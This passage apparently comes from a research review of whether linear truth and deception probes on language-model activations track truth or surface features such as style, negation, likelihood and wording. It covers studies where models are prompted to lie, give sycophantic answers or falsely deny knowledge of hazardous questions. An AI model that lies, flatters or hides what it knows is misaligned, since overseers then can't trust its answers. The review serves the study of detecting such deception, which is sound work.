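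A test of newer models on celebrity news also counts against a large effect of style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 mistook genuine gossip stories for fake ones more often than they did genuine hard news. Rewriting 50 of the gossip stories in a more serious register didn't eliminate these errors. GPT-5.2 called 22% of the originals fake and 32% of the rewritten versions. The models may have been responding to the subject, since celebrity gossip is often unreliable even in a serious style.

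*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models would object to documents that contradicted facts the models knew. The documents ranged from casual posts to scientific articles. The researchers reasoned that a careful model should be more likely to flag an error in a credible-looking document, in a medical document or when more was at stake. No model showed all three effects. In a multiple-choice version of the task, the models usually accepted the false answer from an encyclopedia-style document, even though each had answered the same question correctly at least 80% of the time without it. Because that version used only encyclopedia-style documents, it shows how easily a document can override a model's knowledge, but not whether the style contributed.

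Models respond more clearly when a prompt names the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. They attributed the facts to invented sources and put them in plain tables to remove any effect of style. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference, so the models weren't consistently comparing the sources' reliability.

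Models may contain more information about the reliability of sources than they use when answering. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of real sources correlated at 0.41 with an independent measure of reliability. How much a source changed the models' answers correlated at only 0.089 with that measure, and at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking the source's reliability into account.

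Models respond unevenly even when the prompt states how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the prompt described its source as right 20% of the time, and 58.6% of the time when the stated figure was 90%. GPT-5.4 changed much less. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that a hint made Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen assign more probability to the suggested answer even when the prompt said its source was never right, which should have made that answer less likely. The two results for Gemma are compatible, because a hint can raise an answer's probability without making it the model's final choice.

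Pre-training may give models little practice at comparing sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy on which every model tested fell well short of perfect, notes that models often don't see several documents together during training, let alone several about the same subject. Predicting how one writer will continue doesn't require deciding which of two writers is right. A model could therefore represent both writers well and still ignore their reliability when answering a user's question.

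### Whether truth probes could read the writer

Joshi and colleagues' main probes predicted whether an answer would be truthful before the model gave it. The Alpaca probe used only the question, and the arithmetic probes used the equation up to the equals sign. The kind of writer is an obvious clue for that prediction. A truth probe applied to a complete statement can also use the statement's content.

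That content also makes the two readings harder to separate. A statement that Paris is in Germany suggests an unreliable writer, even if its prose is faultless. A model might therefore represent the statement as false and then represent the writer as unreliable, and a probe that read only the second representation would still give the statement a low score. On isolated, plainly worded statements, such a probe could score the same as one that read truth directly. The two probes would differ when a writer who had made several errors then said something true.

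If a writer's reliability matters mainly while a model is learning, a probe might find no trace of the writer afterwards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to recover the tags from the model's activations when it answered questions about an alias. Linear probes could recover the tag when the alias came before it, but not with the standard definitions, in which the tag came first, even though the tag had affected what the model learned. A truth probe on such a model could respond to a belief acquired from a reliable source without responding to the source itself.

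Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents, then applied truth probes to them. They fitted the probes on general knowledge and tested them on pairs of statements that gave a true and a false answer to the same question. For most of the false claims, the probes scored the false statement as true and the true one as false. The exceptions were mainly blatant errors, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The style of the test statements probably did not cause the reversal, because the statements in each pair differed only in the answer. But the training documents had also made the false claims more probable to the model, so the probes may have been detecting likelihood rather than belief.

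The wording of the training documents may still have affected the model's representations. Slocum and colleagues fitted a different kind of probe to a smaller model, specifically to separate the false claims they had taught it from genuine facts. The probe caught most of the false claims, missing only the most plausible. It partly detected how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the researchers suspect that the probe exploited this. If they are right, the way a document presents a claim can affect how the model later represents the claim, even in a sentence that contains none of the document's wording.

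## What truth probes read in plain factual statements

The best evidence that truth probes respond to truth comes from templated sentences such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Garg found that the surface wording of these sentences doesn't indicate whether they are true. Probes on the activations of large models still classify nearly all of them correctly.

These probes depend on something the model learned in training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted four types of probe to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on statements about animals, and all four reached an AUROC of 1.0 on new statements. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

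When true and false statements share a template, a probe can't tell them apart by surface style, but it might still respond to the association between a city and a country, to common belief, or to an inference that the writer gets such facts wrong.

### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell built one of the earliest truth probes in 2023. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions. They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about that subject. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA-30B. Its probes' accuracy ranged from 69% to 88% across the six subjects.

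Burns and colleagues had meanwhile found a way to fit a probe without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe's scores for the two are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the method searches for the weights that minimise

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The squared sum on the left is smallest when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The term on the right stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, the method was often more than 80% accurate, but it reached only 62% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as GPT and Llama.

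Marks and Tegmark then introduced the templated sets that later studies have reused. They found that probes could transfer between unrelated templates. They fitted probes only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching statements with "smaller". In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". The number-word cue that Garg found in comparisons cannot help a probe classify statements about Spanish vocabulary.

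Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use the directions that probes find. They asked a model to label statements about Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE and shifted its activations along a truth direction while it processed each statement. They scaled the shift to turn the average false statement into the average true one. In Llama-2-13B, shifting along a difference-of-means direction fitted on city statements and their negations moved the verdicts on false translations 85% of the way to the verdicts on true ones. The logistic regression direction moved them only 33% of the way. The two probes were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model uses a direction.

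### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their networks on negated versions of two of the sets, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The table shows the networks' accuracy at three late layers of the 60-layer model.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
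|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts, with no negations in training | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, with negated company statements in training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Company statements | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated company statements, with no negations in training | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated company statements, with negated facts in training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

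Adding negated statements about another subject helped only a little, even though the training data now included the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the networks had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the original datasets.

That property is unlikely to be style. Adding "not" doesn't change a sentence's style, so a detector of careless or sober writing should have scored about 50% on the negated facts. A detector that ignored "not" and relied only on whether terms such as "earth" and "sun" belong together would have scored about 18%, because it would get a negated fact wrong whenever it had got the original right. The networks scored between these two figures, at 37% to 41%, which suggests that they relied partly on such associations.

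The unlabelled method did no better. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to the same kinds of statement, its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the formula because the two scores add up to about 1 and neither is near 0.5.

### Why more data might not isolate truth

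Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that would hold even if probes worked on negated statements. Experimenters must label every training statement correctly, so they have to leave out disputed or vague claims such as "France is hexagonal". The true statements that remain tend to be easy to check, widely believed and printed in textbooks. A probe could track any of these properties instead of truth and score just as well. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and may have learned to recognise the background.

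Training a probe without truth labels doesn't help. For any property *P*, the probabilities that a statement is true and has *P* and that it is false or lacks *P* sum to 1. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would therefore be as consistent across a statement and its negation as one that tracked truth.

One alternative on their list is that a probe tracks whether a sentence is both true and "expressed in the style of Wikipedia". This differs from the writer-reliability reading because such a probe would still have to detect truth. It would give low scores to false sentences, even soberly written ones, and also to true sentences that were carelessly written.

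The more troubling alternatives are properties that don't involve truth at all, such as whether scientists accept the sentence. To separate acceptance from truth, an experimenter would need statements that scientists get wrong, and would have to know the right answers. This objection is logically sound, but it applies to any method that learns from labelled examples. How much it matters for probes depends on whether a rival property can explain the existing results. Negation is a good test of this because it changes some properties and not others.

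### Two directions instead of one

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failures on negated statements to a second direction in the activations. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but it points the opposite way for negated statements. We can write the part of an activation that depends on truth as

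*t* × *g* + *t* × *p* × *q*

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is the general direction, and *q* is the direction that flips.

If an experimenter fits a difference-of-means probe only on affirmative statements, its direction is 2(*g* + *q*). Among negated statements, the difference between true and false is 2(*g* − *q*). If *g* and *q* are at right angles, the probe scores true negated statements higher than false ones by an average of

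4(|*g*|² − |*q*|²)

The probe therefore works on negated statements if *g* is the longer vector, gives reversed answers if *q* is longer, and does no better than guessing if they are equally long. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes *q* cancel out, which would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better when trained on statements and their opposites. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Gemma and Llama models, and their classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements.

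*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeated the comparison at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using probes fitted on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

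The reversal occurs because the relative strength of the two directions changes across layers. At layer 7, the direction that flips explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The researchers therefore regard the two-direction structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of it. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, then aligned.

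Plausibly, early layers represent whether Paris and France belong together, and later layers combine that association with "not" to represent whether the whole sentence is true. Changing one word reverses the middle-layer score, as a change in truth should, and this is some of the best evidence for the statement-truth reading.

Layer choice can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. The model also seems to matter. Bao and colleagues fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version.

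This trend is less impressive for two reasons. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they used only one layer per model. For the 8B models, that was layer 12 or 13, which is about where the two directions are equally strong and a probe's success on negations is least reliable. Some of the failures might have disappeared a few layers later. Still, models much better than Llama-3.1-70B now exist, so the oldest results probably understate how well current models represent negated statements.

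### Likelihood

True and false statements built from the same template can still differ in probability. After "The city of Paris is in", a model gives "France" a high probability, so the true statement is also the more likely text. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated with the log-probability Llama-2-70B gave each statement, at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. A probe that measured only likelihood could therefore have looked like an excellent truth probe on either set.

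Adding "not" reverses the correlation between truth and log-probability, which fell to −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns a high probability to "France", which makes the sentence false. A probe that works on both the plain and negated sets can't be measuring likelihood alone.

Marks and Tegmark also built probes to measure likelihood. They took 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts and ended each with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. Probes trained to distinguish these endings were good at separating true from false statements on Spanish translations, but did worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements were less likely than false ones.

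In Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiment, however, shifting Llama-2-13B's activations along the likelihood direction moved its verdicts on false translations 70% of the way to "true", close to the 85% for the best truth direction. They couldn't fully explain this. They had tested the shift only on plain translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide, so the model may have been using likelihood as evidence of truth. Repeating the shift on negated translations would show whether it was.

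Likelihood also does poorly on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Liu and colleagues classified TruthfulQA answers by the probability the model gave them and were right 56% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe fitted on the same benchmark. This comparison is less decisive than the one on templates because TruthfulQA's true answers contain more negations, which may explain part of the probe's advantage.

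For plain statements, the two explanations may be impossible to separate completely. A model that encodes where Paris is will give "France" a high probability as a result, so a probe could use either the encoded fact or the probability.

### Transfer across kinds of truth

If a probe detects truth in general, it should work on statements that are true for different reasons. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five sets of statements, covering definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Examples include "A triangle has three sides" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes fitted on any one set worked well on the others. For example, the probe fitted on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

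Negation may have contributed to the near-perfect scores. For four of the sets, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write true claims and then make them false, suggesting the addition of "not" or "no" as one method. False statements in all four sets therefore probably contain more negations, which a probe could exploit. Gemini could also change quantities or swap names, so negation can't explain the scores by itself, but a classifier that used only word counts would show how much it contributed.

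The probes failed when a prompt reversed what the user expected. Ying and colleagues placed ordinary true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and labelled the true ones as lies, because the user had asked for falsehoods. A probe trained on these reversed labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary sets.

The probe's AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements falls between two extremes. If the instruction had left the model's representation of truth unchanged, the probe would have learned to give true statements low scores, and its AUROC would have been near 0. It would have been near 1 if the activations had recorded only whether a statement met the user's expectations, because a user who asks for a fact expects a true one. The actual value is closer to 0, so the probe seems to have picked up a good deal of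 literal truth with the sign reversed.

Probes fitted on the ordinary sets also did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on the reversed set and on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The sycophancy result is partly due to the training that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot. Probes fitted on four of the ordinary sets had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

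When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets, it did well on every one, including the two on which the other probes had failed. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one set can miss the general direction. They acknowledge that a probe with thousands of weights could also succeed by adding several specialised directions together. Success on the sets a probe was trained on is weaker evidence of a single representation of truth than success on a new set would be.

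### Transfer across tasks

Results on question answering look much less favourable. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they fitted a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The probes transferred between some of the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere, and training a probe on six datasets didn't make it transfer reliably to the seventh.

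The cosine similarity of two probes is 1 when their directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5. That threshold is a loose standard for "orthogonal", because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The probes for one pair of general-knowledge datasets had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well.

Cosine similarity can also be misleading, because it gives every number in an activation equal weight even if some hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For probes *a* and *b*, and a matrix Σ containing the variances and covariances of the test activations, their measure is

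(*a*ᵀΣ*b*) / √((*a*ᵀΣ*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

Suppose *a* is (1, 1) and *b* is (1, −1), so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the activations' first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted measure is 99/101, or about 0.98, and the probes would score almost every statement alike. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The improvement is not very surprising, because the weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. But it does show that near-orthogonal directions are not good evidence of separate representations.

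The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured don't depend on cosine similarity, so they still need an explanation. One reason may be that their labels describe on-policy responses, which the tested model wrote itself. A model usually gets an answer wrong because it doesn't know better, so their probes may detect signs of uncertainty, which could differ between biology questions and mathematical word problems. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models very likely knew to be true or false. Both studies can therefore be right if representations of truth generalise better than signs of uncertainty do.

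Difficulty limits how well probes transfer, even when the model is given the statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe fitted on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated ones, but did much worse on sums with more steps. Probes fitted on simple city statements also transferred poorly to sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. On these five-city lists, a probe fitted on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57, while one fitted on five-city lists reached 0.82.

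The prompt also matters. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a city statement, the best truth direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Probes fitted without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the researchers added it. But the question also raised the average AUROC of probes fitted on sums and tested on city statements from 0.96 to 1.0. It may lead the model to prepare a "yes" or "no" for both subjects, in which case the probe could be detecting that coming answer.

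Varied training data helps probes work on unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues' probe did well with an average of only 10 examples from each training dataset, and adding more datasets helped more than adding more examples. We would expect this if variety helps a probe avoid relying on the peculiarities of each dataset, though the probe's 70% accuracy on new tasks is still well below the scores on templates.

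### Common belief and unfamiliar names

Marks and Tegmark conceded that city templates can't show whether a probe follows truth or common belief. The transfer of probes from arithmetic to cities helps distinguish the two, because there is no popular opinion about 37 + 15 for a probe to learn. The false sums were wrong by at most 10, so the model had to work out the answer or something close to it. The transfer therefore suggests that the arithmetic and city statements share a representation of correctness.

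Results on fiction suggest that probes track something broader than literal truth. Probes fitted on facts about the world classify the statement that Frodo carried a ring to Mordor as true, even though Frodo never existed. Most readers would do the same, because they take it as a claim about the story. The result would also fit a probe that responded to what a well-informed source would write, a property that is almost indistinguishable from truth in plain statements.

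A probe can also give a confident answer when the model has no information about the subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, wrote templated statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". An ordinary probe, which has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, gave many of them confident scores. They also used a method that allows a third answer, "neither", and found a distinct signal for it across 16 models. The signal for falsehood wasn't simply the opposite of the signal for truth.

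These results weaken the idea that a single line runs from false to true. They also mean a low score might indicate an unfamiliar name rather than a false claim. This matters outside templates, where a misspelling can make a familiar name look invented.

### Typos, odd word order and translation

The study by Haller and colleagues seems to count most against the statement-truth reading. They found that altered statements were harder to separate into true and false. The alterations included one to five typing errors, stray punctuation, word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*, and translation into French and Spanish.

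On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Haller and colleagues summarised the drops on the altered versions by fitting a line relating AUROC to average perplexity. A more negative slope means that AUROC fell faster as the text became less predictable. They also tested the model's answers, using the probability it assigned to "correct" when asked about each statement.

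| Model | Statements | Method | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple facts | Linear probe | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple facts | Small neural network | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple facts | Model's own verdict | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | Small neural network | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenBookQA (school science) | Small neural network | −0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU (exam questions) | Small neural network | −1.76 |
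| Llama 3.1 70B | Simple facts | Small neural network | −1.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Simple facts | Small neural network | −0.07 |

Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but with a single predictor a fully standardised slope can't be steeper than −1, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison. The slopes vary widely between models. Separation in Gemma 3 4B hardly declined on simple facts, and neither Gemma model showed a clear decline on exam questions. The largest Llama model had one of the steepest slopes, which is surprising because Bao and colleagues found better transfer to negations in stronger models.

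The effect also depends on the kind of change. Translation reduced separation considerably without raising perplexity, so unpredictability isn't the only cause. Errors in the machine translation might explain part of the loss. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the activation probes' separation. That result is compatible with the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found, because Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the negated statements. The activations contained the information, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements could still have learned a direction that doesn't work for negated ones.

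Training new probes for each kind of alteration is a good way to test whether the information survives, but it makes the study a poor test of whether probes track the writer's reliability. If probes respond to signs of a careless writer, typos should lower every score, and AUROC can miss such a shift, as it could with the medical exam questions. Suppose true statements average 2 and false ones −2, and typos lower every score by 3, so the averages fall to −1 and −5. The original probe, with its cut-off at 0, would now call most true statements false. But the AUROC would stay the same because the gap between the groups would still be 4, and a newly trained probe would have a lower cut-off.

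Haller and colleagues measured a narrowing of that gap. We would expect this if typos and strange word order made statements harder for the model to interpret, whether or not the model also associated them with unreliable writers. To test for that association, they would have had to keep the original probe and compare its average scores for clean and misspelt versions of the same statements.

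## What happens to probes when style and wording change

An experimenter can test whether style affects a probe's scores by keeping the probe fixed and changing the text's style, wording or subject matter. Suppose a probe was trained on sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". A change of style might give "Arr, the Eiffel Tower be in Paris, matey", a change of wording "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower", and a change of subject matter "Copper conducts electricity". All these sentences are true, so a probe that detects truth should give them all high scores.

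Most of the experiments closest to this design use deception probes, which predict whether a model was lying when it wrote an answer, or whether it had been instructed to lie. The model being probed usually generates these answers itself, whereas earlier experiments used templated statements.

### Eight styles

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) varied the style of answers from four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. Kumar fitted logistic regression to the activations at the last token of each answer to tell the two groups of answers apart. When the answers were in a plain style, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

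Kumar then applied the same probes to eight other styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter one. Next, Kumar trained new probes on plain answers and answers in four of the styles, and tested them on the remaining four.

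| Training answers | Test answers | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Plain | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Plain and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Plain and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The second and fourth rows cover different sets of styles, so part of the recovery could come from testing on four easy ones. That can't explain the whole recovery for the larger model. If the original probe had already averaged 0.983 on those four styles, its average of 0.485 over all eight would require an average of −0.013 on the other four, which is impossible. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives a possible average of 0.539, so the difference in styles could in principle explain the whole recovery.

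The collapse shows that a probe trained on one style can rely on something that depends on that style. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects unreliable writers. As with the medical exam questions, the AUROC presumably wouldn't show whether the probe scored every pirate answer lower. For the AUROC to fall to 0.485, the probe must have relied on a difference between honest and dishonest answers that disappeared in other styles or reversed in some of them. Some of the styles are also characters, and a model answering as a pirate or a child may represent its own honesty differently, apart from any change in spelling.

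The recovery supports the view that truth representations track falsehood rather than style. A probe that had learned only how dishonest answers sound in five styles shouldn't work on four more. Gemma's activations must therefore contain some signal that persists across styles, even though a probe trained on plain answers doesn't isolate it.

Training on varied styles may help by cancelling out the effect of style. In the earlier example of sober and careless statements, the difference of means was (2, 1.6), but it would have been (2, 0) if half the statements in each group had been sober. Kumar's additional styles may also make cues specific to one style less useful during training.

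### What the surviving signal could be

A signal that persists when style and wording change may not track whether the answer is true. Kumar labelled answers as deceptive based on the system prompt, but the models sometimes answered correctly even when prompted to lie, so 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive.

If all the answers labelled honest were true, a perfect detector of false answers would rank a pair from these data correctly when the "deceptive" answer was false, and at chance when it was true. If 29% of the "deceptive" answers were true, its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. If 41% were true, it would be about 0.80. Kumar's probes reached 0.998, so they must have detected something besides false answers, possibly the instruction to lie or an intention to follow it. Either signal could survive the changes in style if the same instructions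 preceded the answers in every style.

Natarajan, Jain and Arora (2026) found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in how well probes performed. A probe's score may depend more on how the experimenter asked for honesty and deception than on a general representation of lying.

Kumar ruled out one confounder, the model's uncertainty about its next token. The strongest correlation between that uncertainty and the probe's scores was 0.454, and removing the contribution of uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

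Kumar's argument that deception has no single direction is less convincing, because an ordinary linear probe, which scores answers along a single direction, reached an AUROC of 0.998. The argument relies partly on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A probe restricted to the first component reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while one that used five components exceeded 0.90 for every model. This shows only that the linear probe's direction isn't the first component. A stronger objection to a universal direction is that Kumar's probes transferred poorly between kinds of deception.

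### Reworded questions

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) appears to show that changing the wording can impair a probe more than changing the subject matter. Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five small models, then trained one copy further on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A probe then had to identify which copy an activation came from.

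Zolfaghari fitted the probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on MMLU exam questions in biology, chemistry, history, philosophy, mathematics and physics. In a separate test, Zolfaghari reworded 106 TruthfulQA questions using three methods: replacing individual words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the questions into another language and back. The last column gives the range over the three methods.

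| Model | Original questions | New subjects | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, three training runs | 1.000 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.54–0.56 |

The results on new subjects are hard to reconcile with Zolfaghari's conclusion that the direction depends heavily on the surface phrasing of the training questions. A college physics question shares much less wording with a TruthfulQA question than a paraphrase of that question does. If the direction depended on the original phrasing, it should have failed on the exam questions too.

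The probe more likely detected which copy of the model was answering than whether the answers were honest. Zolfaghari found that probes could also distinguish copies trained on random data splits unrelated to honesty, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Further training therefore leaves detectable traces in a model whatever the data contain. The same traces would be present when the copies processed exam questions, which would explain why the probe transferred so well. But Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the copies in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings. If so, their traces may also have been different, and the original probe would have failed even without any rewording.

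Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely separate because their directions are almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B. But each pair of copies could have a fingerprint in a different direction, and two unrelated fingerprints would also have a similarity near zero, since random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space average about 0.01. The study is a useful warning about comparing fine-tuned models, but it provides little evidence that rewording defeats truth probes.

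The altered factual statements that Haller and colleagues tested can't settle the question either, because the researchers trained a new probe for each alteration.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

The strictest way to control wording is to compare lies and honest answers that use the same sentence. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't. A detector that used only the style of the reply would have an AUROC of 0.5 on this comparison.

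Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, made this comparison with data from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that open models wrote. In one of its datasets, models say whether they know the answers to hazardous questions. In most of the lies, the model denies knowledge that other tests showed it had.

Without the control, wording gives the lies away. Llama-3.3-70B told 139 lies in this dataset, 125 of which were denials. Only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers were. A rule that flags every denial therefore catches 89.9% of the lies and wrongly flags 6.75% of the honest answers. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

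0.5 + (0.899 − 0.0675)/2 = 0.916

Al Zami and colleagues used this dataset to examine persona directions, which Mahadik and Skapars proposed in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026). Researchers find a persona direction by having a model play several deceptive characters and several honest ones, averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other. This requires no examples from a lie-detection dataset, so the direction can't reflect that dataset's peculiarities.

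At Llama's middle layer, the direction built from the original set of characters had an AUROC of 0.593 on the hazardous questions. Al Zami and colleagues added four characters who deny knowledge they have and six who are honest about what they know, which raised the AUROC to 0.912, almost the same as that of the rule that flags every denial. A direction built from the ten new characters alone detected denials rather than lies. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

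The researchers then kept only replies with matching wording. For Llama, every remaining reply was exactly "I do not know the answer." For Gemma, only the opening sentence was the same. The table gives AUROCs for the best of three persona directions, for an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, and for a knowledge direction described below. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

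| Model | Lies, honest denials | Best persona direction | Ordinary probe | Knowledge direction | Top 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78, 112 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494, 729 | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435, 128 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34, 85 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

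The persona directions did no better than the best random ones on Llama and Qwen, and matched them on Gemma. On Mistral, the direction from the original characters scored clearly higher, so persona directions don't always depend entirely on the wording of the reply.

The comparison with random directions is essential because some of them reached an AUROC of 0.733, while the score of 0.721 is well above the usual benchmark of 0.5. With 78 lies and 112 honest denials, a score above about 0.58 would be unusual if the two groups differed only by chance. The random directions' high scores therefore suggest that the groups' activations differed in many ways, probably because the replies answered different questions.

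Al Zami and colleagues expanded the original 30 role-play questions to 150, covering more situations and forms of deception, but this did not solve the problem. On Llama, the expansion lowered the persona direction's AUROC on the full hazardous-question dataset by 0.134. Most of the drop came from new questions to which an honest character could truthfully reply "I don't know". We would expect this if the direction detected denials, because those replies made denials less characteristic of the deceptive characters.

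The new questions also gave no general benefit. Adding 30 questions similar to the originals gave an average AUROC of 0.904 over five datasets, while adding 30 varied ones gave a median of 0.890. Variety helped Kumar's probes because it broke a link between style and deception. It may not help when the new examples keep such links or create others.

### A direction for what the model knows

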